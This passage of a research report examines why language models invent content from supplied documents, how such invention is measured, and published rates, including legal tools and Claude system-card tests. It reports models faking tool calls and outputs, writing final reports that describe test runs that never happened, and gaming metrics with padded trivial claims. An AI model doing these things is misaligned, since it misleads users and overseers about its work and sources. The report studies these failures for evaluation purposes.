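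At 32,000 tokens, the best model invented an answer to 1.19% of these questions. The best rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 every model was above 10%. Part of this rise comes from a change in which models were tested, since only 11 ran at 200,000 tokens and GLM-4.5, one of the best at 32,000, was not among them. But GLM-4.5 itself also got worse with length, answering about 97% of all questions correctly at 32,000 tokens and 87% at 128,000, though this drop also includes errors other than invention.

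An earlier study with the same method, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems (2026)*, has invention rates for single models:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 10.2% | – | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 40.9% | 9.6% | 15.2% |

GLM-4.6, an older relative of GLM-5.1, became almost useless on these questions at full length. Qwen3-Next-80B did worst on the shortest input, which you wouldn't predict from attention alone. Length raises the risk for most models, but how much depends heavily on the model. The documents in both studies also come from templates, so they are more uniform than a client's files.

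Roig also found that a model's ability to find information in documents is separate from its ability to notice when the information is missing. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-235B answered about 90% of all questions correctly, but it invented answers to more than 20% of the questions the documents didn't answer.

Output length also matters. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation (2025)* found that in summaries of long documents across four domains, hallucinations were disproportionately common towards the end, especially in longer summaries. This fits the work on attention, because by the last page of a memo the model has a lot of its own prose to draw on, and an early mistake can look like support for a later one.

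In long agent tasks, the model may also have to continue from a summary of its own transcript, as in Harvey's harness. Suppose Harrow asks by email for an 8% discount from January, but the summary includes only "Harrow wants a discount". When the model later reaches the part of the memo that needs the percentage, it can reopen the email, which is still in the folder. If it doesn't, it must leave the figure out or make one up, and a rubric that requires the figure doesn't reward leaving it out.

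A mistake in the summary is worse than an omission. If the model wrongly writes "12%" there, it treats that figure as part of the record from then on. It may then follow its context perfectly and still put an invented figure in the memo. A measure like the lookback ratio could miss this if it counted the summary as supplied text.

However, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models (2026)* recommends summarising as a remedy, by dividing a long source into chunks, summarising each one and combining the summaries before doing the main task. This is sensible when the user wants the overall picture and the full text does not fit in the context window. It is a poor choice when the task depends on exact figures and clause numbers, as many LAB criteria do. Harvey and Applied Compute have not published how often an invention followed a summary, so the size of the effect in their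 runs is unknown.

### Files that never arrived

Sometimes the model doesn't have the contents of the documents it appears to have. An upload fails, or a scanned PDF contains images of pages but no text. The user sees the file in the conversation and asks for a summary. The model may have only the filename, and one like "Harrow_lease_2024.pdf" suggests a landlord, a tenant, a rent and a term.

Agents can also invent content when a tool returns an error or cuts off a long file. The harness for GLM-5.1 limits how much text a tool can return, which keeps the context from filling up but can leave out the last pages of a contract. Unless the tool's output clearly shows that text is missing, the model may write about the whole contract after seeing only part of it.

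When the file is missing or won't open, the previous causes combine. The request implies that the file exists, the model knows from training what a typical lease says, and no text contradicts what it invents. Training tasks probably make this worse. Developers usually check that a task's files are there, so a model gets little practice at replying "I can't open this file" and is rarely rewarded for it. The claim about developers is a guess, since few of them publish how they build their tasks.

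Roig tested a controlled version of this situation by asking about companies and details that were absent from the documents, although the model still had other documents to check. Researchers also test it directly by asking about an attachment they never supplied. More careful reading can recover a passage lost in a long input but not a missing file, so the only good response is to abstain.

### What fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts does

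Training can also damage what a model knows. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on facts such as the capital of a region, 8,000 that the models already knew and 8,000 that they did not. The researchers then tested them on other facts they had known before fine-tuning. Accuracy rose to 93% while the models learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as they learned the new facts. When the researchers trained only on familiar facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

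Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries invented places were in, and found that the damage depended on the places' names. Some names resembled those of real cities, like "Bergadena", and others were random labels, like "Loc_fcfb46ee". After the model learned a million facts about the city-like names, its accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points, compared with at most 4 points for the random labels. They attribute this to the model storing similar names in similar ways, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it slightly more likely to place Milan in Greece.

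Two methods limited this. Updating only the attention layers let the model learn the task but almost none of the new facts. Self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, cut the loss from 15 points to about 2 while the model still learned the new facts.

These questions all came without documents, and the training was supervised fine-tuning on example answers. RL on legal files is different because the facts are in the folder, so the model doesn't need to memorise them. Fine-tuning a model on finished memos about fictional companies, without the files, would be closer to the harmful case, because a name like "Crestview Software Solutions" looks much like a real company's.

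Kaplan and colleagues also argue against an older explanation, that fine-tuning on unfamiliar answers teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows. If that were the full explanation, the random labels should have done as much damage as the city-like names. This is a good argument about forgetting, but they counted only mistakes on facts that the model used to know. Their test would not detect whether a model had become readier to answer questions it *never* knew the answer to, and this readiness is what matters most when a document doesn't contain the answer.

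Fine-tuning on new facts may also affect reading more directly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs (2025)* measured how much attention a model pays to a person's name in a question, and how learning new facts changes it. Adding a small number of familiar facts late in training restored the earlier pattern and reduced hallucination. A model also needs to attend to names when it reads a contract, so fine-tuning on new facts might make it a worse reader, but the experiment did not involve documents.

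### Which cause produces which invention

The experiments rarely sort their errors into invented source items and invented findings, so the following matches are partly inference.

| Cause | Most likely result | Example from the acquisition memo |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to answer | A specific figure, date or clause number where the task demands one | The wrong schedule for the customer consents |
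| Knowledge from training | A source item typical of such documents, or an outside fact presented as coming from the files | "Schedule 4.2", or the regulatory inquiry |
| Long input or a lossy summary | A finding that combines real details wrongly or restores a lost one | A 12% discount for Harrow |
| Missing or unreadable file | An account of a whole document, with both invented items and invented findings | A summary of an email that never opened |
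| Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts | A wrong fact from memory, which may end up in the memo as a finding | The wrong home country for a real customer |

A single invented item can have several causes. The model might produce "Schedule 4.2" because the list of schedules dropped out of its summary, the phrase is common in such agreements, and the rubric gives no credit for a blank. Changing one condition at a time can help show which causes matter. If the error disappears when the model gets the agreement alone, the length of the input probably contributed. If it disappears only when the instructions give credit for saying "not found", the model could probably have abstained without that change.

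## How is a statement checked against the source documents?

Whether invention became rarer during training depends partly on how it is counted. Harvey and Applied Compute counted rubric criteria that went from fail to pass. Other researchers split an answer into claims, mark the unsupported words, check the citations, or remove a document and see what the model writes. These methods can give very different scores to the same text.

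### A memo to score

Take the three files from the acquisition example again, and suppose that none of the agreement's schedules lists contracts that need consent. The model writes this memo:

| | Sentence | Source the memo cites | What the files contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Harrow is a customer of the company." | Customer list | The same |
| 2 | "Harrow brings in half of the company's revenue." | Customer list | $4 million out of $8 million |
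| 3 | "The seller reports that Harrow has asked for a discount." | Purchase agreement | The email says this, not the agreement |
| 4 | "Schedule 4.2 lists the contracts that need a customer's consent." | Purchase agreement, Schedule 4.2 | No such schedule and no such list |
| 5 | "The documents disclose a regulatory inquiry into the company." | None | Nothing |
| 6 | "Harrow pays $4 million a year and has been a customer since 2015." | Customer list | The $4 million, but no date |

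A careful reader would find three inventions (the schedule, the inquiry and the date) and one real passage attributed to the wrong file.

### Splitting the answer into claims

Sentence 6 is half right, so a single verdict on it would mislead. A common solution is to split the answer into claims and test each one. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, do this in four steps:

1. A language model splits each sentence into claims that make sense on their own, keeping every number, date and negation. It works without the documents, so they can't influence how it words the claims.
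2. A program cuts the documents into overlapping chunks of 25 sentences. A judge model compares each claim with each chunk and labels it as supported, contradicted or absent.
3. The judge then compares each claim with the full text, because several chunks may each hold part of the evidence.
4. If any claim is still contradicted or absent, the whole answer counts as hallucinated.

Their example shows why step 3 matters. An answer about a free-trial policy says that verified new users can get one extension of seven days. One sentence of the policy restricts the extension to the free trial, another restricts it to new users who have verified their identity, and a third sets its length at seven days. No single chunk supports the claim, but the three sentences together do. The answer also promises priority email support, which the policy does not mention.

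Yu and colleagues tested the method on 408 answers that people had carefully labeled, using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the judge. The method caught 72% of the hallucinated answers, and 84.5% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. Vectara's commercial detector raised no false alarms but caught only 27% of the hallucinated answers.

The usual score is

share of claims unsupported = unsupported claims ÷ all claims

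The memo has seven claims, because sentence 6 contains two. The files do not support three of them, so the share of unsupported claims is 3/7, or 43%.

That number depends on how the memo is split into claims. Another splitter might turn sentence 4 into "the agreement has a Schedule 4.2" and "Schedule 4.2 lists the contracts that need consent". The score would then be 4/8, or 50%. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) warns about this effect, and also about splitters that add claims that aren't in the text or leave out some that are.

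It is also easy to lower the share without removing any inventions, by adding trivial statements. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score. Adding seven such statements to the memo lowers its share from 43% to 21%, although all three inventions remain. *Core* therefore counts only claims that are informative and not repeated. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) addresses the problem in the splitter, which it penalizes for producing fragments like "1998 exists".

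These fixes don't help when the added claims are useful. If a model learns to report more correct figures in each memo, its error rate per claim falls even if it invents as much as before. A reader who wants to know how many errors to expect in a memo also needs the count per document.

### Precision, recall and what a rubric measures

He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, made the task easier by replacing the documents with a list of short claims. The model has to write a biography, a summary or an answer from those claims and add nothing. Their benchmark has about 1,200 tasks of eight types. If C is the set of claims supplied and C′ the set of claims in the output, then

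precision = claims in C′ that C supports ÷ all claims in C′

recall = claims in C that C′ supports ÷ all claims in C

The share of claims unsupported is 1 − precision, while recall falls when the model leaves something out. Two of the task types let the model choose which claims to use, so He and colleagues score only precision there. The other six require every claim, and for these they use F1, which is low if either number is low:

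F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-4o did best among the existing models that He and colleagues tested. On the two selective task types, its precision averaged 90.2%, but only 67.7% of its outputs were free of unsupported claims. On the other six, 27.9% of its outputs were perfect. He and colleagues conclude that even leading models hallucinate in over 70% of those outputs. That figure overstates how often models invent claims, as this report defines invention, because an output that adds nothing but omits one claim is also counted as imperfect.

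Two other results show how a score can mislead. Pasting the supplied claims together word for word gives a perfect score, so the researchers had a separate model rate how well each output followed the instructions. The pasted lists averaged 2.0 out of 5, compared with 3.75 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 1% on biographies that credited one famous person with another's achievements, such as Oscar Wilde with discovering quantum mechanics. It had mostly refused to write them, so the low score reflected a failure to follow the instruction rather than invented claims.

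Their test of support is also stricter than the one used here, since it requires a claim to mean the same as a supplied claim. Read literally, that test would reject sentence 2 of the memo, because the customer list gives two amounts but not the fraction.

Grading with a rubric written from the documents is much more like measuring recall than precision. The grader takes points from the documents and looks for each one in the answer. Suppose the rubric has four criteria, which require the memo to give Harrow's share of revenue, give the $4 million, report the discount request, and cite the email for that request. The memo meets the first three and scores 75%. It would get the same score without the schedule, the inquiry and the date, because no criterion covers them.

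A rubric's author can add a criterion that forbids a particular false statement, but has to think of the statement first. The author might expect a model to confuse two customers, but probably not to invent a Schedule 4.2.

### Marking the unsupported words

Human annotators often mark each unsupported stretch of text, or span. The best-known collection of such labels is *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), built from 2,965 tasks. In each task, a model answers an everyday question from three web passages, summarises a news article, or describes a restaurant or bar from structured data and reviews. Six models from 2023 did every task, producing 17,790 answers.

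Two annotators independently compared each answer with its source. They marked each unsupported span and classed it as a conflict with the source or as baseless information, and as evident or subtle. A third person reviewed cases where the annotators disagreed considerably. There were 14,289 unsupported spans in 43% of the answers, and baseless information was much more common than conflicts. The 43% figure is now less useful than the labels because the models are old.

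Some of the labelling rules are debatable. Niu and colleagues count a true fact as a hallucination if the source lacks it, though they tag such cases so that others can exclude them. They also count it as a hallucination when a model reads a missing value as "no". If the field for outdoor seating is empty and the model writes "there is no outdoor seating", the claim is baseless. Reading an empty cell in the customer list as zero revenue would be the same mistake.

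The memo has three unsupported spans in 57 words, or 5.3 per hundred words. Niu and colleagues use this density to compare models. Padding lowers this density, just as trivial claims lower the rate per claim.

Annotators have more trouble agreeing on where a span begins and ends. One might mark all of sentences 4 and 5 plus "since 2015" (21 words), while another might mark only "Schedule 4.2", "a regulatory inquiry" and "since 2015" (7 words). Both have found the same three inventions, but scoring the second annotator's words against the first's gives a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5. In RAGTruth, the two annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers but 78.8% of spans.

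Annotators also miss a lot. Yu and colleagues report that when a later team re-annotated 408 of the RAGTruth answers, the number of labelled spans rose from 86 to 865. A stricter standard or smaller spans could explain part of the increase, but it is too large for the original labels to have been close to complete. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which describes a newer benchmark, reports that after two rounds of training, its annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed.

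### Detectors that do not quote the source

Annotation is slow, so researchers train models to mark the unsupported spans. In *RLSeek*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied a detector that reasons step by step before listing them. On each of the three kinds of task in RAGTruth, the reasoning was around 20 percentage points more likely to contain no quotation from the source when the detector found none of the right text than when it found at least some.

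In one example, an article about a restaurant mentions takeout and catering. A detector that doesn't quote the data writes that the catering services are consistent with it and reports no hallucination. One that has to copy out the relevant entries finds an entry for takeout but none for catering, so it marks "catering services" as a hallucination.

The 20-point gap is only a correlation, and hard cases could cause both the missing quotation and the failure. Huang and colleagues also trained a detector with an instruction to quote the source and a penalty for reasoning steps that quoted nothing or misquoted it. It reached a span F1 of 57.5%, compared with 54.4% for the same 7-billion-parameter model trained with neither. Asking GPT-5 and o3, two larger OpenAI models, to quote the source raised their scores by about one point. Quoting seems to help, but missing quotations can explain only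 a small part of the failures.

GPT-5 did worse than the small trained detector, with an F1 of 43.2% even when it quoted. It found 74% of the text that annotators had marked, but only about 31% of what it flagged had a label. Some of the unlabeled text it flagged is probably hallucinated, since the original annotators missed many spans. A detector trained on RAGTruth also has an advantage because it has learned where the dataset's annotators tend to draw the boundaries.

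### Following the citations

If the answer cites its sources, one can check each citation in two stages. The first is to look up whether the cited item exists. This needs no judgement, but the lookup must be specific enough: the purchase agreement is a real file, so a program that checks only filenames would accept the citation to Schedule 4.2. The second stage is to have a person or a model judge whether the cited passage supports the sentence. There are two standard scores:

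citation recall = sentences that their cited passages fully support ÷ all sentences

citation precision = citations that help to support their sentence ÷ all citations

In the memo, only sentences 1 and 2 are fully supported by the source they cite, so citation recall is 2/6, or 33%. If a citation counts as correct only when its sentence is fully supported, two of the memo's five citations are correct, and precision is 40%. The statement about the regulatory inquiry lowers recall but doesn't affect precision, because it has no citation. A model can therefore raise its citation precision by leaving its weakest statements uncited.

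Sentence 3 fails here although it passed the claim test, because the claim test accepts support from any file.

*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) combines both citation scores with two other measures into Trust-Score. One of the added measures deals with answers that are right but not drawn from the documents. Suppose a good answer has five points and the supplied passages contain three of them. Under ordinary scoring, a model that keeps to the passages can get at most 3/5, while a model that adds the other two from memory gets 5/5. This measure counts only the three points in the passages, so both models get full marks.

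This removes the reward for using knowledge from training but does not penalise it. Their other measure penalises it in one case. If the passages support none of the expected points, the model should refuse, and it loses credit if it answers. Trust-Score is the average of the refusal, answer and citation scores.

An average score can hide a serious fault in one part. In ASQA, one of Song and colleagues' test sets, the passages could not answer 338 of the 948 questions. Self-RAG, a system based on Llama-2-7B, answered all 948 and still got a Trust-Score of 49 out of 100, while plain Llama-2-7B refused every question and got 9. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot detect when a model answers from memory even though the passage contains the answer.

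### A genuine quotation for an answer reached another way

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) examines that case with an example. A model writes that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or already known it and then looked for a document that agreed. The paper calls the second behaviour *post-rationalisation*. The citation is correct in both cases, so comparing the text with the source cannot show which one happened.

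Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested for it in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. A model with 7 billion parameters answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer into a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

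The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one based on RAGTruth. The model's output was deterministic, so the added words caused all of these changes.

The experiment shows that a citation can be weak evidence of what the model used. Khan and Bhuyan go a little too far when they treat each move as a sign that the original citation was unfaithful. A model could learn the answer from the Ledger article and then choose its citation by matching words, in which case the answer was still based on the source.

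Under the definition used here, a post-rationalised statement is still grounded if the source supports it. Post-rationalisation matters more as a warning, because a model that answers from memory will do well while its memory agrees with the files but start inventing when asked about something only the files contain.

### Taking the evidence away

One can test whether an answer depends on a document by removing the document and asking again. *Bounding Hallucinations*, by Parcalabescu, describes a version of this test from the company Aleph Alpha, using a supply contract as the example. The contract gives a buyer ten working days after finding a defect to report it, and the buyer sends a signed letter after 15, so the notice is late. Without the ten-day clause, the remaining text still requires notice in writing. The letter meets that requirement, so a careless model answers that the notice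 is valid. It should answer that the documents do not settle the question.

The method finds the deciding sentence automatically by hiding one sentence at a time from the model and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer falls. It then builds one version of the text that keeps the most important sentences and another that removes them. *Completeness* is how often the model answers correctly with the evidence, and *soundness* is how often the model abstains when the evidence is removed. A correct answer from memory in the second case counts as a failure of soundness.

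The two kinds of failure combine into a single error rate e, and on questions that the model normally gets right, the grounding score is

1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

H is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. The score is the minimum share of the answer's information that must have come from the document. It falls quickly as the error rate rises, from 0.71 at 5% to 0.53 at 10% and 0.19 at 25%.

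To check a memo, someone has to rerun the whole task once for each piece of evidence, with that piece removed. Suppose that without the customer list, the new memo leaves out Harrow's revenue, but without the email, it still reports a request for a discount, perhaps because large customers often ask for one. The model then passes the revenue test and fails the discount test. Removing the list alone would prove nothing about sentence 1, because the email also names Harrow as a customer.

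A bigger limitation of removal is that it can't test the memo's actual inventions, because the documents contain no passage about Schedule 4.2 or the inquiry to remove. It measures how readily the model would invent something if the evidence were missing. Roig's questions about people and companies that appear nowhere in the documents measure much the same thing.

### Where the verdicts differ

| Sentence | Claims or spans | Citations | Rubric | Removal |
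|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harrow is a customer | Pass | Pass | No criterion | Not tested |
| 2. Half of revenue | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Discount request | Pass | Fail | Content passes, source fails | Fail |
| 4. Schedule 4.2 | Fail | Fail | No criterion | Nothing to remove |
| 5. Regulatory inquiry | Fail | Fails recall, no effect on precision | No criterion | Nothing to remove |
| 6. $4 million, since 2015 | Second half fails | Fail | Pass | Pass for the $4 million |
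| **Score** | 43% of claims unsupported | Recall 33%, precision 40% | 75% of criteria met | 1 of 2 tests passed |

The claim test and the spans identify exactly the three inventions. The citation scores count them together with the wrong file cited in sentence 3. If the model corrected only that citation, recall would rise to 50%, precision to 60% and the rubric score to 100%, with every invention still in the memo. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that the model had become better grounded, but only its citations would have improved.

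### When the grader is wrong

All these checks, except looking up whether a cited item exists, depend on somebody's judgement, so two studies could use the same method on the same answers and report quite different rates if they chose different judges. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a stronger open-weight model, their method caught 98% rather than 72% of the hallucinated answers in the set of 408, with slightly more false alarms. On a larger set, the share of flagged answers that were really hallucinated fell from 78% to 66%.

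A judge that doesn't see the source documents can only guess whether a statement is supported, since a reference to "Schedule 4.2" sounds plausible whether or not the schedule exists. LAB's grader seems to have this limitation.

Even a good judge can distort a low rate. Suppose a model invents 2% of its claims, and a judge with the files catches 90% of those but also flags 3% of the supported claims by mistake. Then

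measured rate = 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.7%

More than half of the flagged claims are false alarms. If training now halves the true rate to 1%, the measured rate falls only to 3.9%, so a large improvement looks like a small one. Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

To estimate those error rates, people have to check a sample of claims against the files, including claims the judge accepted. They should repeat this check after training, because the model's remaining inventions may be more plausible and the judge may miss more of them.

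## How often do current models invent document content?

Published rates run from 0.2% of sentences in one test to 79% of questions in another, mostly because the tests measure different things. One tests how a model responds when asked for a file that nobody supplied, while another counts the errors in a finished legal memo. A rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how the test was designed. Questions that a model must answer from memory don't measure how often it invents document content, because a model can know a great deal and still misreport a contract.

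### When the file or the tool is missing

Anthropic has run the same two tests on several Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes two sets of 500 prompts. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports how it tested a new model.)

In the first set, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool for this. It should say so, and it can offer a command for the user to run. The response fails if it makes up the output and leads the user to believe a tool ran. In the second set, the prompt refers to something that is missing, such as an attachment, the contents of a template slot or an earlier conversation. The model should ask for it.

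Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, has scores for four models. The scores for older models come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the April card.

| Model | Responses without invention, tool missing | Responses without invention, reference missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.0% | – |
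| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.1% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 80.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.8% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |

The April card gives its percentages only in a chart. They are non-hallucination rates, although the caption labels them hallucination rates. Anthropic writes in the same section that Mythos Preview hallucinated least, and the June card gives that model's non-hallucination rates as 85% and 94%.

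The jump from 26.0% to 84.8% on the tool prompts is a poor measure of progress because Anthropic built that set from prompts on which Opus 4.6 had hallucinated. Suppose two models each invent something on 10% of ordinary prompts, their failures are unrelated, and each always responds to a given prompt in the same way. If a tester keeps only the prompts that the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second about 90%. Real models vary from one attempt to the next, which is presumably why Opus 4.6 still scored 26%. The filter also makes the prompts harder than ordinary requests, so Opus 4.8's score doesn't show that it invents tool output one time in 20 in normal use.

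Comparisons among the later models are safer, because Anthropic did not choose the prompts based on those models' failures. The later models' scores do not improve steadily. On the tool prompts, Opus 4.8 invented something in about 25 of 500 responses, compared with 76 for Mythos Preview. On the missing references, Mythos 5 did so in about 90, compared with 31 for Mythos Preview. With 500 prompts, chance typically moves a score by one or two percentage points, which could explain the difference between 91% and 92% but not the fall from 94% to 82% on the missing references.

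Anthropic attributes the fall to Mythos 5 being more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline. This explanation fits the comparison with Opus 4.8, which did better on both sets, but fits the comparison with Mythos Preview less well, because the two Mythos models did about equally well on the tool prompts.

The second set also mixes cases that are more and less relevant to document work. A model that summarizes an absent contract invents findings, but one that plays along with a conversation that never happened may not mention a document at all. Anthropic does not break the score down, so Mythos 5's 18% is not its rate for missing attachments. Both tests also use only single messages, so neither covers an agent that opens nine files and gets an error on the tenth.

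When Anthropic's researchers read the responses in April, they found that earlier models had often written fake tool calls and results, as if they had really queried a database. Mythos Preview consistently wrote that it lacked the tool. Fake tool calls are especially hard for users to spot because they look like records of something that happened.

### Claude models since June

Neither test appears in the honesty section of Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 or its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

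The closest evidence for Mythos 5.1 is an audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions. In each session, one Claude model probed Mythos 5.1, sometimes playing the user and sometimes faking tool results, and another scored the session for several dozen faults. One of these faults was "input hallucination", which means making up or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than earlier models.

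The audit is good for ranking models but not for estimating how often they invent document content. The judge scores nearly every session for nearly every fault, so the average depends partly on how many sessions gave the model a chance to invent anything. The measure also counts misreadings of real files. Anthropic acknowledges that the audit has limited coverage of long sessions, in which a model may have to work from a summary of its own transcript.

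The result also weakens the explanation that Anthropic gave in June. Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions answered from memory, yet it did better on input hallucination. Apparently, a model that answers more readily from memory doesn't always invent file contents more readily. This evidence is only suggestive, because the audit and the June test are so different.

Anthropic uses a classifier to measure a related problem, in which a model's final report contradicts what the model did during a training task, for example by describing a test run that never took place. On the same set of tasks, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. It flags only clear cases, so the true rates are probably higher. These reports describe the model's own work rather than a source document, but a false account of a tool's output is close to an invented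 finding.

All of these scores are for Claude, so they can't show whether other developers' models improved in the same way.

### Summaries and answers from a supplied text

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, runs a leaderboard that covers many more developers. Each model summarises a set of articles, and a Vectara detector called HHEM judges whether each summary is consistent with its article. Vectara later replaced the original test with a harder one, aimed at models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It does not publish the articles, which makes it hard for developers to train on them and for outsiders to check the verdicts. According to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, Vectara's leaderboard covered more than 100 models and used version 2.3 of HHEM when it was last updated on 11 May 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 after that update.

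The measured rate depends on the detector as much as on the articles. The Vectara detector that Yu and colleagues tested caught only 27% of hallucinated answers, with no false alarms. At that rate, a model that invents something in 10% of its summaries would appear to do so in 2.7%. The ranking of models could also be wrong, since a model with subtle inventions would look better than one with obvious inventions. The leaderboard's detector may be better than this one, but a low rate is still weak evidence unless people also check the summaries.

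*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tries to fix this with a judge called FaithJudge. People first mark the hallucinations in several models' summaries of an article. FaithJudge then uses these marked examples to judge another model's summary of the same article. It agrees with human judgements notably more often than existing automatic methods. However, it needs human labels for every article, and the examples may help less with inventions unlike those already marked.

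FACTS Grounding, the leaderboard by Jacovi and colleagues at Google, is stricter about usefulness. Its prompts include documents of up to 32,000 tokens and ask for a long answer based only on the text. Three judge models check whether the document supports the whole answer and disqualify answers that avoid the request. At the launch in December 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 83.6%. The other 16.4% includes disqualified answers and misreadings, so it is not a rate of invention. The result is also two years old and may not reflect current models.

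### Details inside the documents

A model that handles a missing attachment well can still invent a date that a long contract does not contain. Roig's unanswerable questions measure this second problem most directly. At 200,000 tokens, every model he could test invented answers to more than 10% of them, and GLM-4.6 reached 79% in the earlier study with the same method. Neither figure includes the strongest current models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which may do much better.

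Anthropic's June card includes a small test of careful reading that uses code instead of prose. The model receives a codebase and a question that looks easy but requires tracing function calls through several files to answer correctly. A model that skips the tracing guesses what the code does from a variable name, much as it might guess a rent from a lease's filename. Mythos 5 missed only one question, and Opus 4.8 did about as well. Anthropic calls its tests of this kind relatively simple "toy" evaluations and warns that they predict less about long contexts, where it expects most of the failures.

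In the same month, Mythos 5 read supplied files almost perfectly but invented something in 18% of its responses to missing references. Roig found a similar split among open-weight models. Careful reading is evidently not enough to prevent invention, at least when the referenced material is missing.

### Legal work

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools on just over 200 questions and checked the answers by hand. LexisNexis' Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4 without a legal search tool hallucinated on 43%. These results are still quoted, but the products ran on models available in 2024. The rates also include wrong statements of the law and real citations that fail to support a claim, so invented cases account for only part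 of each rate.

The newest comparable figures are from Artificial Analysis, which checks finished legal documents against the client's files. GPT-6.2 Astra averages 0.06 material hallucinations per task, so at most about 6% of its documents contain any. Muse Spark 1.3 averages 1.68, but the share of its documents affected can't be calculated from that average, because a few very bad memos could account for much of it.

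Harvey's 0.2% for its Assistant product looks far lower still, but it counts sentences. If every sentence had an independent 0.2% chance of being unsupported, a memo of 50 sentences would contain at least one such sentence with a probability of

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Per document, Harvey's figure is not obviously better than GPT-6.2 Astra's, although a 50-sentence memo is just an example and Artificial Analysis counts only the errors that matter. Harvey's rate is also based on three or four sentences out of 1,688, so the true rate could easily be half or double the reported one.

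The rates of 17% and 33% in 2024 and 6% in 2026 come from different tasks, so they don't show a decline in legal AI's error rate. Magesh and colleagues asked legal questions that required the tools to search for the relevant law, while Artificial Analysis supplies the files and asks for a finished document. Those files contain everything the model needs, but its answers are much longer, which gives it more chances to make mistakes.

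### Do newer models invent less?

Newer models mostly invent less document content than older ones, but a model's release date is not a reliable guide. In Anthropic's tests, models released since April 2026 generally did better than older ones, and the September audit suggests the same pattern. However, Mythos 5 scored about the same on missing references as Sonnet 4.6, a smaller and older model. Differences between developers can also be larger than those between generations, as with the 28-fold gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3.

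It is harder to tell whether models have improved more on missing documents than on details within long ones. Only missing documents have a test with scores from several generations of leading models, and the largest gain there, from 26% to 95% on the tool prompts, depends heavily on how Anthropic chose the prompts. The long-document studies mostly compare models at one point in time. Comparing the gains would require running an old and a new model on both kinds of test.

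I still suspect the gain is larger for missing documents. A model can often detect an absent attachment from a short prompt, but it has to search an entire 200,000-token folder, and rely on the result, to establish that the folder never mentions a start date. Developers can also easily write thousands of prompts with missing attachments and train on them. But the fall from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 suggests that even the easier skill can get worse while a model improves at almost everything else.

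## How can invention fall when nothing in the reward penalises it by name?

When a criterion requires the real figure and there is no explicit hallucination penalty, a model loses the same reward for inventing the figure as for omitting it. Whether training then makes invention rarer depends on the model's other attempts at the task, because most RL methods for language models compare each attempt with the others.

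### From scores to advantages

The best-known of these methods is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Harvey and Applied Compute do not name the algorithm that trained GLM-5.1, but nearly all the experiments below use GRPO or a close relative. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, write the advantage of attempt i, whose reward is rᵢ, as

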